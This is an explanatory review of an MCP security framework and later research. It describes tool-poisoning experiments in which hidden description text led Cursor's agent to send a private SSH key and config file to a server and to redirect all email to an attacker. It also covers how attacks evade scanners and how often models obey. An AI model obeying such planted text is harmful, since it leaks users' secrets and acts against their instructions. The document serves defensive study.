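# Narajala and Habler's enterprise security framework for the Model Context Protocol

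## The paper, its threat model and its place in MCP security research

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Before then, developers who wanted a language model to query a database or send an email had to build a separate connection for each service. With MCP, they can build a connection once and reuse it across applications. Adoption has been fast. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an adoption tracker updated monthly, reported about 656 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to mid-November 2026 and 64,935 servers in the official registry.

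Security researchers Narajala and Habler published *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* in April 2025, when MCP was less than five months old. They listed the threats companies face when using MCP and recommended several layers of controls against them, but did not test any of the controls.

### How a request travels through MCP

The host is the AI application that a user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It contains a client, which uses MCP to communicate with a server, a separate program that offers tools and data.

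*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a flight from London to New York. The client requests a list of tools from the booking server, which returns tools for searching flights, picking seats, making reservations and taking payment. Each comes with a tool description, which explains what the tool does and how to call it. The host places these descriptions in the model's context, next to the user's request. The model picks the search tool and fills in the cities and dates. The client sends this call to the server as a message in JSON-RPC, a common format for calling functions in another program. The server queries the airline's database and returns the flights. The host adds them to the model's context, and the model either writes a reply or picks another tool.

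When an ordinary program books flights through an API (a fixed interface that one program offers to others), a developer has already read the documentation, decided which calls to make and written them into the code. Later changes to the documentation don't affect those calls. A model using MCP reads a tool's description while it works, so the wording affects what it does next. In experiments by Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, clients were more likely to select a tool if its description contained a phrase such as "this tool should be prioritized", even when the tool was inferior or potentially harmful. Hou and colleagues gave no figures for the size of the effect, but its direction shows that whoever writes a description gains some influence over the models that read it.

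This weakens the usual methods of security review. Reviewers can trace an ordinary program's possible paths before release. Errico and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance the sequence of tools an AI agent will call, because the agent chooses each step based on what it has just read. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) says that attacks on conventional APIs mostly exploit flaws in code, while MCP adds attacks on how the model interprets what it reads. Narajala and Habler's leading example is tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description or parameters.

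### Where the paper came from

Narajala worked at Amazon Web Services and Habler at the financial software company Intuit. According to a note in the paper, the work is separate from Narajala's job at Amazon. Narajala and Habler posted the first version on 11 April 2025 and a revision, with corrected typos and more references, on 2 May. The preprint's record lists no journal or conference.

The paper draws heavily on a survey by Hou and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which had appeared about two weeks earlier. Narajala and Habler adopted its description of host, client and server, and its division of what a server offers into tools, resources (data the model can read) and prompts (reusable templates). Hou and colleagues grouped risks by stage of a server's life, with three each for creation, operation and update. During creation, for example, an attacker can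 register a server as "mcp-github" and hope that users mistake it for the genuine "github-mcp". During the update stage, a user who returns to an old version because of a compatibility problem can reintroduce a flaw that the developers had already fixed.

The survey by Hou and colleagues gave each threat only a few lines on remedies. Narajala and Habler set out to supply the detail, and they regrouped the threats by the part of the system where they arise. This suits a company that has to divide the work among its teams, but it loses some of the survey's information about when threats arise. For example, their list has no separate entry for reverting to a vulnerable old version.

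### The threat model

Narajala and Habler built their list with MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method for finding threats to AI agents. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog that February. MAESTRO divides an AI system into seven layers, and an analyst asks what could go wrong at each. Narajala and Habler also used STRIDE, an older checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They read the existing literature and the MCP specification, and reasoned by analogy from known weaknesses in APIs and web services. They then ranked the risks by a qualitative judgment of likelihood and impact.

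The resulting list has 21 threats: eight to servers, four to clients, two to the host, three to data sources, three that involve tools and one that involves prompts. Each has a label for every layer it concerns. The table counts these labels, and the total is more than 21 because six threats have more than one.

| MAESTRO layer | What it covers | Threats with this label |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation models | The AI model and its training data | 3 |
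| L2 Data operations | Handling of outside data | 4 |
| L3 Agent frameworks | Agent logic, protocols and use of tools | 12 |
| L4 Deployment infrastructure | Hardware and software that run MCP | 3 |
| L5 Evaluation and observability | Monitoring and diagnosis | 1 |
| L6 Security and compliance | Access controls, policy, regulation | 4 |
| L7 Agent ecosystem | Dealings with people, outside tools and other agents | 1 |

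The labels work well for some threats. Server compromise is labeled L4 and L6, since an attacker may get in through a badly configured machine or weak access rules, which different teams usually handle. Indirect manipulation, the paper's name for attacks such as prompt injection, is labeled L1, L2 and L3. The attacker's text arrives with outside data, the model follows it, and the agent software executes the resulting tool call. A defender could in principle interrupt the attack at any of those points.

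The labels are less useful for problems specific to MCP. More than half of the threats are labelled L3, so that label does little to distinguish them. Tool poisoning is labelled only L3, although the attack depends on a model that follows planted text (L1) and often on an outside supplier who plants it (L7). The paper's labels also refer to an older edition of MAESTRO. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, version 2.0 has ten layers instead of seven.

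Narajala and Habler follow their list of 21 threats with seven that they consider critical for companies: tool poisoning, data exfiltration (theft of data through a tool or server), covert command-and-control channels, compromised updates, subverted access controls, denial of service and insecure configuration. They do not explain how they got from the first list to the second. Command-and-control channels and compromised updates have no entry among the 21.

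### The controls

The recommendations follow two principles, defense in depth and Zero Trust. Defense in depth means using several independent controls, so that one failure does not leave the system unprotected. Zero Trust means checking each request individually, wherever in the network it comes from.

Narajala and Habler sort the controls into three groups. The server-side controls are network segmentation, a gateway that inspects traffic, hardened containers, monitoring of the machines, vetting of tools and their descriptions, and stronger authorization through OAuth, the standard that lets a user allow one program to act on an account held elsewhere without sharing a password. The client-side controls are Zero Trust itself, temporary access rights, continuous checks during use, cryptographic proof of where a tool came from, and validation of inputs and outputs. The third group covers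 leak prevention, logging, incident response and the hosting of public or multiple servers. Table I matches threats with controls in six rows, one of which covers both covert channels and compromised updates.

| Threat | Main controls in Table I |
|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Content rules for tool descriptions, semantic analysis of descriptions, behavior monitoring, sandboxed execution |
| Data exfiltration | Output filtering, redaction, alerts on response size, anomaly detection |
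| Covert channels and compromised updates | Network segmentation, tool isolation, cryptographic verification, supply-chain security, file monitoring |
| Subverted identity or access control | Stronger OAuth, temporary access, multi-factor login, continuous validation |
| Denial of service | Rate limits, resource quotas, blocks on automated traffic, redundancy |
| Insecure configuration | Secure defaults, detection of configuration drift, audits |

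A corporate security team would recognize most of this. The row on tool poisoning departs furthest from standard practice, because the team has to examine what a text means as well as whether code is safe.

Table I lists each threat with a description and controls but doesn't rate likelihood or severity, although Narajala and Habler write in their conclusion that it contains qualitative risk assessments that help a company set priorities. A company that can implement only three controls this year would have to choose them without guidance from the paper.

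The "client-side" heading is also misleading. One control under it is a fresh authorization check for every request. A server or gateway has to make this check, because an attacker who controls the client can leave it out. Much the same is true of message validation, which Narajala and Habler place at the points where messages enter the system. If a company assigned everything under this heading to the people who maintain the client, its servers would not enforce these checks.

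### Three places to run the servers

Narajala and Habler describe three ways to deploy MCP inside a company. The strictest puts every MCP component in an isolated network zone with its own firewall rules, monitoring and possibly its own identity system. Narajala and Habler suggest it for finance and healthcare because the boundaries are clear and auditors can follow them. But it costs more to run and can cut the MCP systems off from the rest of the company's infrastructure.

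A company can instead place its MCP servers behind an API gateway it already has, a checkpoint that inspects, limits and logs traffic. This is probably the quickest route, and it applies the same rules to all of the company's APIs. The protection depends on how good the gateway is, though, and Narajala and Habler warn that a company may still need MCP-specific logic beyond it. A gateway that only checks credentials and counts requests will let a poisoned tool description through, because the description arrives as a well-formed message from a permitted server.

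The remaining option is to run the components in containers under an orchestration platform such as Kubernetes, which starts, stops and connects them automatically. The company gets fine control over each component and can scale up easily, but it needs staff who know how to configure the platform. Narajala and Habler restrict hardened containers to servers without a code execution environment and do not say what should house the others. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, addresses those servers in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), to which staff from Anthropic, Google and Amazon contributed. The Coalition says that servers that run model-written code should always run in a sandbox, and that an ordinary container is not a strong enough boundary by itself.

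In all three patterns, the company hosts the servers. But many MCP servers run on an employee's laptop, where the host application starts the server and exchanges messages with it directly, so the messages never cross the network where a corporate gateway sits. The Coalition for Secure AI treats this all-local arrangement as a separate pattern and notes that such a server typically runs with the same privileges as the user.

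In July 2026 the project also released a version of the protocol with a stateless core, in which client and server no longer maintain a session at the protocol level (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the release candidate notes, a remote server that used to need deep packet inspection at the gateway can now sit behind a plain load balancer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes the gateway pattern cheaper to operate, but the security reason for inspection remains, because a harmful instruction is in the content of a message, which a load balancer does not examine.

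### Admitted limits and loose citations

Narajala and Habler acknowledge several weaknesses in their framework. The full set of controls requires expertise, new tools and continuing staff time. Traffic inspection and some cryptographic checks add delay. Outside tools are hard to vet, and detailed policies are hard to apply consistently across many of them. Strict controls can also hinder developers, and attack methods change quickly.

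Narajala and Habler's most important admission is that their validation is "primarily conceptual and scenario-based". They write that little public data existed on real attacks or on how well particular countermeasures work, which was a fair excuse in April 2025. But they do not walk through the scenarios, so a reader cannot check whether the controls would have stopped the attacks. In the abstract they promise an analysis of MCP implementations, but in the methods section they describe work on the specification, the literature and analogous technologies. Their closing assurance that companies can "confidently harness" MCP is too strong for this evidence.

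Some of the paper's citations do not support its text. Its source for tool poisoning is a news article dated February 2024, nine months before MCP existed, so the article cannot document an attack on MCP tool descriptions. The paper also names Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a basis for its recommendations, but the reference leads to another of the institute's reports, on attacks against machine learning. These errors do not make any of the controls wrong, but readers should consult the original standards before relying on the paper's account of them.

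### Other frameworks, and who has to act

The paper's early promotion came from its own authors and their colleagues. Habler and Narajala both helped lead work on secure AI agents at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. *Securing AI's New Frontier*, an OWASP blog post they wrote with colleagues, summarized the paper, described it as viral and announced that it would feed into an OWASP guide on securing agent applications. The post and the planned guide gave the paper's advice a way to reach practitioners, but the post was not an independent review.

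Later frameworks cover much of the same ground from different starting points. Errico and colleagues, who work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, start with the adversary. They consider outsiders who plant instructions in data, suppliers who distribute harmful servers, and the agent itself, which can leak a secret or work around a block because it is trying to finish its task. The last case matters because it involves no attacker. Narajala and Habler's entries on unstable model behavior come close to covering it, but an agent can cause this kind of harm while working as its designers intended. Errico and colleagues propose five groups of controls, many of which a gateway could enforce. They did not measure how much enforcement would slow the system, so their framework has little more evidence behind it than Narajala and Habler's.

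The Coalition for Secure AI says its document covers almost forty MCP threats, but it numbers only 34: seven specific to MCP, eight familiar ones that MCP changes or amplifies, and 19 conventional ones. If this classification is right, a company with sound ordinary security has already dealt with a large part of the problem. The Coalition also criticizes existing risk frameworks, including MAESTRO, for assuming that components behave predictably. This is slightly unfair to Narajala and Habler, who list unpredictable model behavior as a threat. But most of their controls check identities, message formats and network routes, and a manipulated model can misuse a tool while passing all of those checks.

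The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, published its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* in April 2026, and the US National Security Agency published its own guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in May. The NSA document's reference list includes the Coalition's work and another paper that Narajala co-wrote, but not the one he wrote with Habler.

In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) at Old Dominion University argue that earlier research describes attacks without settling who must stop them. They assign each attack to one of six layers: the model's provider, the host, the client, the server, the network transport, or the registry and supply chain. For each attack they name a primary defense, at the earliest point where someone can enforce it, and a secondary one in case the first fails. They compare six earlier works in a table and find that none assigns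 responsibility for enforcement to a particular party.

Narajala and Habler's paper is not among the six, and it only partly fits the description. It is about defense. Table I pairs threats with controls, and the text often specifies where a control belongs, such as in a gateway or a container. Rostamzadeh and colleagues chose mostly benchmarks and studies of attacks for their comparison, which made the field look more focused on attacks than it was.

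However, their criticism about responsibility holds. Table I omits who should operate each control and which control should act first. For example, Narajala and Habler list the screening of tool descriptions, a defence against tool poisoning, as a server-side measure. That works when a company runs its own servers, but an outside supplier may be the attacker and would not remove its own malicious descriptions. The company then has to screen them in the host, the client or a gateway that it controls. Narajala and Habler do not distinguish between these two cases.

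### Complexity inside companies

An interview study gives some idea of how much of this advice companies could put into practice. For *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners at eight internet and financial companies. Of these, 80% found systems with MCP more complex than systems in which a model calls functions directly, though they generally expected the MCP systems to be easier to maintain later. All 20 said the main obstacle to repairing a fault was locating it, and 16 mentioned a lack of standard diagnostic tools.

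These answers are about MCP itself, not Narajala and Habler's controls, so they support the paper's warning about complexity only indirectly. But each gateway, sandbox and authorization check adds another place where a call can fail, and these teams already struggled to find where calls were failing.

The security answers are more relevant to the paper. Only 30% of teams had detailed permissions for individual API functions, and most of the others only distinguished administrators from regular users. Only 20% of participants reported proactive defenses such as prompt injection detection. Chen and colleagues also write that the industry has no relevant guidelines on security measures, more than a year after Narajala and Habler published theirs. The sample is small and was chosen for expertise, so the percentages are weak evidence about companies in general. But even among these experienced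 users, several of them senior architects, most were on teams that did not yet have the detailed permissions on which much of the framework depends.

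## Tool poisoning: hidden instructions in a tool's description

On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published its *MCP Security Notification*, which introduced the term "tool poisoning" and described two experiments on the AI agent in the code editor Cursor. Narajala and Habler posted their paper ten days later and do not cite the notification, but the two experiments are a useful test of their advice.

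### Two experiments on Cursor

In the first experiment, Cursor connected to a malicious server that offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also took a free-text note as input. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files before adding, put their contents in the note and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. One file was Cursor's MCP configuration, which often holds credentials for other servers. The other was a private SSH key, which can give access to remote machines. The agent read both files and sent them to the server.

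Cursor's agent could already read the user's files, so the attacker did not have to break into anything. The agent sent the files' contents out in the note, as part of an ordinary tool call. The model received the whole description, while the user saw a simplified version.

For the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one with another addition tool. The addition tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address, supposedly for technical reasons. The agent then sent every email there, even when the user named a different recipient. The attack didn't require the agent to call the addition tool. Descriptions from all connected servers share one context, so text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

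### What the recommended controls would have caught

Narajala and Habler recommend treating tool descriptions as potentially executable content. Their first defenses are a strict schema, which is a fixed format that every description must follow, and sanitization, which removes or encodes things like script tags and unexpected directives. A schema would have accepted both descriptions, because each was valid text and the note was a valid text field. Sanitization might have stripped the tags around the hidden instructions, but the sentences between the tags would still have reached the model unless the software flagged them as directives.

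Pattern matching and semantic analysis had a better chance of catching these attacks. The first description named a private key file and included instructions for the model to conceal what it was doing, both of which are rare in legitimate calculator tools. The second named no sensitive file, but it contained instructions about a tool on another server. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that looks for such cross-references, on the same day that Narajala and Habler's paper appeared. Semantic analysis could also catch a reworded version of either attack, because it examines the meaning of the text.

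Comparing a tool's requested permissions with its stated purpose would probably have missed both attacks. Neither addition tool needed any special permission, because the agent supplied the file access in one case and the trusted server sent the email in the other. A careful reviewer might have wondered why a calculator needs a text note, but the note is an input, which a comparison of permissions doesn't cover.

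Sandboxing means running a tool in isolation and restricting or recording what it does. In both experiments, the malicious tool's own code could simply add two numbers. If the server ran on the user's machine, a sandbox without network access could have stopped it from passing on the stolen files, but a remote server would have received them in the call itself. A sandbox around the addition tool would have had no effect on the email.

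A behavioral baseline records what a tool normally does so that software can spot deviations. A newly installed calculator has no baseline, although monitoring the agent might have flagged that it read a private key while doing a sum. Baselines work better against the email attack, in which a familiar tool suddenly sends everything to one unfamiliar address. However, the alert comes too late to stop the first message unless the system holds that message back.

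Narajala and Habler also suggest machine learning models trained on legitimate and malicious tools. These could in principle have recognized both descriptions.

Narajala and Habler's leak-prevention filter inspects responses from the server, but in the first experiment the files were sent in a request. Their gateway rules do cover request parameters and could look for the text of a private key, but Invariant Labs points out that an attacker can tell the model to encrypt the data first.

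### How well scanners work

Content analysis is therefore the control most likely to have stopped both attacks, but its value depends on its error rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company screens 10,000 descriptions, 100 of them poisoned, and its detector catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The detector misses 10 poisoned descriptions, and reviewers get 585 alerts, of which 495 are false and only 90, about 15%, are real. If only ten descriptions were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real. Narajala and Habler give no error rates for their detectors, so a company can't estimate this workload from the paper.

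In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested a simple scanner that flags instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers. Six of those nine descriptions only named a related tool, for example to recommend it instead. The scanner missed attacks in another language, attacks phrased as policy statements and attacks placed outside the description. At these rates, the invented company would catch about 44 of its 100 poisoned descriptions and wrongly flag about 713 harmless ones.

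More sophisticated detectors may do better. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026), trained text classifiers performed well at separating malicious descriptions from harmless ones. No single feature identified the malicious descriptions, and the classifiers had to use context. This supports Narajala and Habler's preference for semantic analysis over pattern matching alone.

But good results on one set of attacks may not carry over to another. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) tested detectors on descriptions optimized to deceive agents, and none caught more than 6.36% of those from the stealthiest method. One prompt-injection detector flagged every harmless description, because tool descriptions naturally read like instructions. Scanners that also examine a tool's code have a similar problem with false positives. For *MalTool* (2026), two researchers inspected 200 real-world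 tools that a combination of scanners had flagged, and found no explicit malicious behavior in any of them.

In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the scanner to check the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' responses. Across eight kinds of attack on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it cut the average success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%. There was no sign that the scanner helped against the two attacks closest to Invariant Labs' experiments. Average success went from 75% to 70% for descriptions that demand an unnecessary preliminary call, and from 55% to 60% for descriptions that alter the user's parameters. These small changes could be noise, because Birhan and colleagues ran only five variants of each attack once per model.

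### How often models obey

A poisoned description that gets past a scanner still has to influence the model. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark to test whether it does. It contains 1,348 test cases based on 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers, and each case pairs an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. Depending on the case, the poisoned tool imitated the function the user wanted, posed as a background check, or changed the parameters of a legitimate call, as in Invariant Labs' email experiment. An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action.

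Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed parameters worked best, succeeding 46.7% of the time. Models almost never refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. The small model Qwen3-8b, for example, followed the hidden instructions in 14.0% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on.

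They also found that when they copied attacks from a benchmark of poisoned tool outputs into tool descriptions, the success rate fell to almost zero. They concluded that an effective poisoned description needs an action, a condition that triggers it, and a plausible reason for it. Both of Invariant Labs' descriptions had all three.

The models in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 newer and older models in 11 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and through one direct connection to a model. They executed the models' tool calls instead of only recording them. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, with very large differences between models.

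| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, so more capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable. Mistral's newer models, however, resisted less well than its older ones. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

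A test server confirmed the theft of a planted secret in only 255 of the 2,113 successes; most of the others were calls that contained the attacker's address. The attacks also used published techniques, which may have appeared in some models' training data. An attacker who writes new text for a particular model could succeed more often.

Still, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of LangChain, a popular framework, replied that their library was not the right place for validation. Narajala and Habler discuss vetting tools at length, but they do not advise companies to compare how well models resist poisoned descriptions.

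### Can a filter separate data from instructions?

Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, argue that no filter can solve this problem completely. Many computer systems keep commands and data in separate channels so that the machine does not run data as a command. In MCP, both reach the model as natural language in one context. A filter can remove phrases it recognizes, but there are endless ways to phrase an instruction, and the model may follow any that get through.

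They assess how far a company can trust a control with four questions:

1. Can a unit test, a small automated check of a piece of code, prove that the control works? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Can an attacker get around it without exploiting a bug? If not, confidence is high.
3. Does it work predictably within the server but fail against threats from outside? If so, confidence is medium.
4. Can an attacker get around it with encoding, new phrasing or the model's unpredictability? If so, confidence is low.

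A check that rejects expired access tokens passes the first two questions and gets high confidence. A filter against prompt injection can pass a unit test on known phrases, but it gets low confidence because an attacker can use other phrases.

Krakauer and Schaad applied the questions to the OWASP MCP Top 10, a list of ten major MCP risks, and assigned each risk to the layer that can best address its root cause.

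| Layer | Confidence | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Server | High | Exposed tokens and secrets; excessive permissions; weak authentication and authorization |
| Server | Medium | Supply-chain tampering; command injection |
| Gateway | Medium | Poor logging; shadow (unapproved) servers |
| Protocol | Low | Tool poisoning; subversion of the agent's intent; context injection and over-sharing |

Tool poisoning is in the bottom row partly because a server cannot access other servers' tool descriptions. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, the email server could not read the addition tool's instructions.

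Krakauer and Schaad say that anyone who applies the questions will get the same layer and confidence level. As written, the questions determine only the confidence level, and choosing the layer requires a separate judgment about the root cause. Krakauer and Schaad also don't report having anyone else try the method. They leave out defenses in the host and client, which makes tool poisoning look more like a problem that only a new protocol can address, even though the host could screen descriptions or keep servers in separate contexts.

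They tested the mapping on a company's file-transfer server, using the access that one author or team member had as a project participant. The access controls worked as predicted, and the server rejected expired tokens and stayed within its permissions. An attempt to mark outside content as untrusted failed because MCP has no way to carry or recognize such marks. Session isolation was also limited, since content from several servers still ended up in a shared context.

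The team also left out masking of sensitive fields to preserve functionality, and it left gateway controls to customers. These product decisions are weaker evidence because they don't show that the controls would have failed. The case study reports no test of tool poisoning and no attack success rates.

Krakauer and Schaad mention Narajala and Habler only once, as a closer point of comparison than broader work on AI agents. Later they compare their own framework with taxonomies, scanners and gateways in general, and say that it adds the responsible layer and a level of confidence. Narajala and Habler include neither. They list semantic analysis of descriptions alongside cryptographic checks without saying that the cryptographic checks are much more dependable.

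Filters can't guarantee safety, as the argument about data and instructions shows, but a partial filter can still be worth having. Krakauer and Schaad accept this and call sanitization a partial control. In the invented example, the detector let 10 of 100 poisoned descriptions through. If the model obeyed a quarter of those, two or three attacks would succeed, compared with 25 without the detector. This assumes the detector and the model fail independently, which they may not, because a description that reads like a normal company policy could cause both to fail.

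### Prompt injection is missing from Table I

Narajala and Habler list prompt injection as a threat, but Table I has no row for it. The row on tool poisoning covers descriptions and parameters, but an attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or document that a tool returns.

The paper's text offers some protection, saying that the gateway should check responses for suspicious patterns and that public servers should sanitize their inputs. But the gateway check is aimed at tool poisoning, command injection and data theft, and the sanitizing applies to material going into the server. The output filters mainly look for sensitive data, so they could pass a document that contains no secrets but includes instructions for the model to send some. A company that worked from Table I alone could screen every tool description and still be exposed to instructions in returned documents.

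### Asking the user

The paper also never recommends asking the user to confirm individual tool calls. The closest control is an extra login step for sensitive calls, which establishes who the user is but not whether they want the action. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the MCP specification as saying there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call.

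Cursor's confirmation prompt would not have helped much. Cursor asked the user to approve the addition tool, but Invariant Labs found that its window hid the full input, including the SSH key, even in the expanded view, so the call looked to the user like ordinary addition.

Showing people more detail reduces unsafe approvals but does not eliminate them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description, 43.3% when they saw the exact arguments, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's original restrictions and a full log. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 39 seconds with the log. Many of the unsafe requests depended on earlier steps, so the arguments alone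 did not reveal the problem, whereas a wrong email address would be easier to spot.

Many applications don't ask the user to approve tool calls. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications and found that 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. Another 20.0% had neither this step nor a list of permitted tools or servers. A language model did most of the labeling from source code, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 98.3% of the cases they checked. The study excludes commercial products such as Cursor. Yao and colleagues found no approval step in the default settings of 32 of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits.

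Applications could guard against this by asking for approval more often, but they would also prompt people unnecessarily. Yao and colleagues paired 25 applications with a sample of tools that can delete data, send messages or do other lasting harm. By default, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If applications asked about every tool not labeled as read-only or non-destructive, this would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that looked dangerous but were not, the share that triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see constant prompts may stop reading them. Sandboxes can reduce the number of prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut prompts in its coding agent Claude Code by 84%. This approach relies on someone configuring the sandbox correctly.

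Yao and colleagues assume an honest server. In a poisoning attack, the attacker writes the labels as well as the description, and could mark the addition tool as read-only so that it never triggers an approval prompt. Companies using Narajala and Habler's framework would therefore do better to set their own rules for which calls need approval, and to show the full arguments when asking for it. Users could then see the attacker's email address before the message was sent. The stolen files could still get through if the model had encoded them first.

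## Unauthorized access to tools

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, describe a company's customer-records server that had no login. The company intended it for internal use, but anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Zhou and colleagues reported the problem, which is now listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-61510.

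The server accepted calls from any MCP client, so an intruder did not need hidden instructions. Narajala and Habler's identity and access controls address this kind of failure, and Krakauer and Schaad put such controls in their high-confidence group.

### The controls on a single request

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant for a customer's phone number, and the assistant needs to call a lookup tool on an MCP server. Narajala and Habler recommend that the assistant's client first prove its identity to the authorization server, which issues access tokens. The client can use mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, or sign a statement with a private key. Either method makes it hard for another program to pose as the assistant. They also recommend that the employee log in with a second factor as well as a password, so that a stolen password isn't enough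 to log in.

The authorization server then issues a short-lived token whose scope is limited to reading contact details, so a thief can't use it to delete records or use it next week. The token also specifies its audience, the one server that should accept it. If a malicious server receives the token and sends it to the payroll server, the payroll server should reject it because the audience is wrong.

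An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so Narajala and Habler recommend binding it to the client that obtained it. One method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). Practical DevSecOps' *What Are Sender-Constrained Tokens (DPoP) in MCP?* explains that the client signs every request with a private key tied to the token, so a copied token is useless without that key. Mutual TLS can also bind the token to the client, using the client's certificate. Neither method helps if malware on the employee's machine can use the client's private key.

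With just-in-time access, the system grants the employee access to the records for this task and withdraws it afterwards, so an attacker who takes over an idle account gains less. Narajala and Habler also want access to depend on the device, the location, the time and the declared purpose of the call. The purpose is weak evidence if the agent declares it, because a misled agent can give a plausible one.

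The last control is to check authorization again on every request. If the company revokes the employee's access because a laptop is missing, the next call fails even though the session began legitimately.

Replacing a 30-day access token with a 5-minute one cuts the maximum time a thief can use a stolen copy by a factor of 8,640, but the harm may fall by much less. At an assumed 20 records a second, a thief could copy 5,000 records in just over four minutes. Many clients also hold a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens without another login. A thief who steals that too may be able to continue after five minutes.

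Short-lived tokens don't stop an agent misled by hidden text, because the agent has a fresh token and the right key. Narrow scope limits the damage, because an agent with read-only access can't delete anything. But it can still read records and pass them on through another tool.

### How many servers are open

Zhou and colleagues looked for servers like the customer-records one by searching for traces of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each one an MCP handshake, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

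Of the 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% doesn't measure how many companies are leaking records.

CraftedSignal (2026) summarizes work by Wiz Research, which found unauthenticated MCP servers in many cloud environments, including those of Fortune 500 companies. Akamai researchers examined three popular MCP servers, for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS, and found flaws that included missing authentication and unauthenticated access to data.

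### Flaws in servers that do use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues then tested servers that had a login. Because registering clients manually would have taken too long, they focused on servers with dynamic client registration, which lets a new client sign itself up with an authorization server.

| Stage of selection | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Live remote servers | 7,973 |
| Servers with OAuth | 2,428 |
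| Servers advertising dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| After removing 387 duplicates and 32 that required no login | 699 |
| After removing 573 untestable servers and 7 with abnormal logins | 119 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. Software flagged 379 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. (The paper's counts for individual flaw types add up to 335, an unexplained difference.) Flaws in dynamic registration affected 115 servers, or 96.6%. Flaws related to open client environments, where clients run on machines outside the server operator's control, affected 102, or 85.7%. Ordinary OAuth mistakes affected 28.6%, and 15.1% had flaws in how they logged in to another service on the user's behalf.

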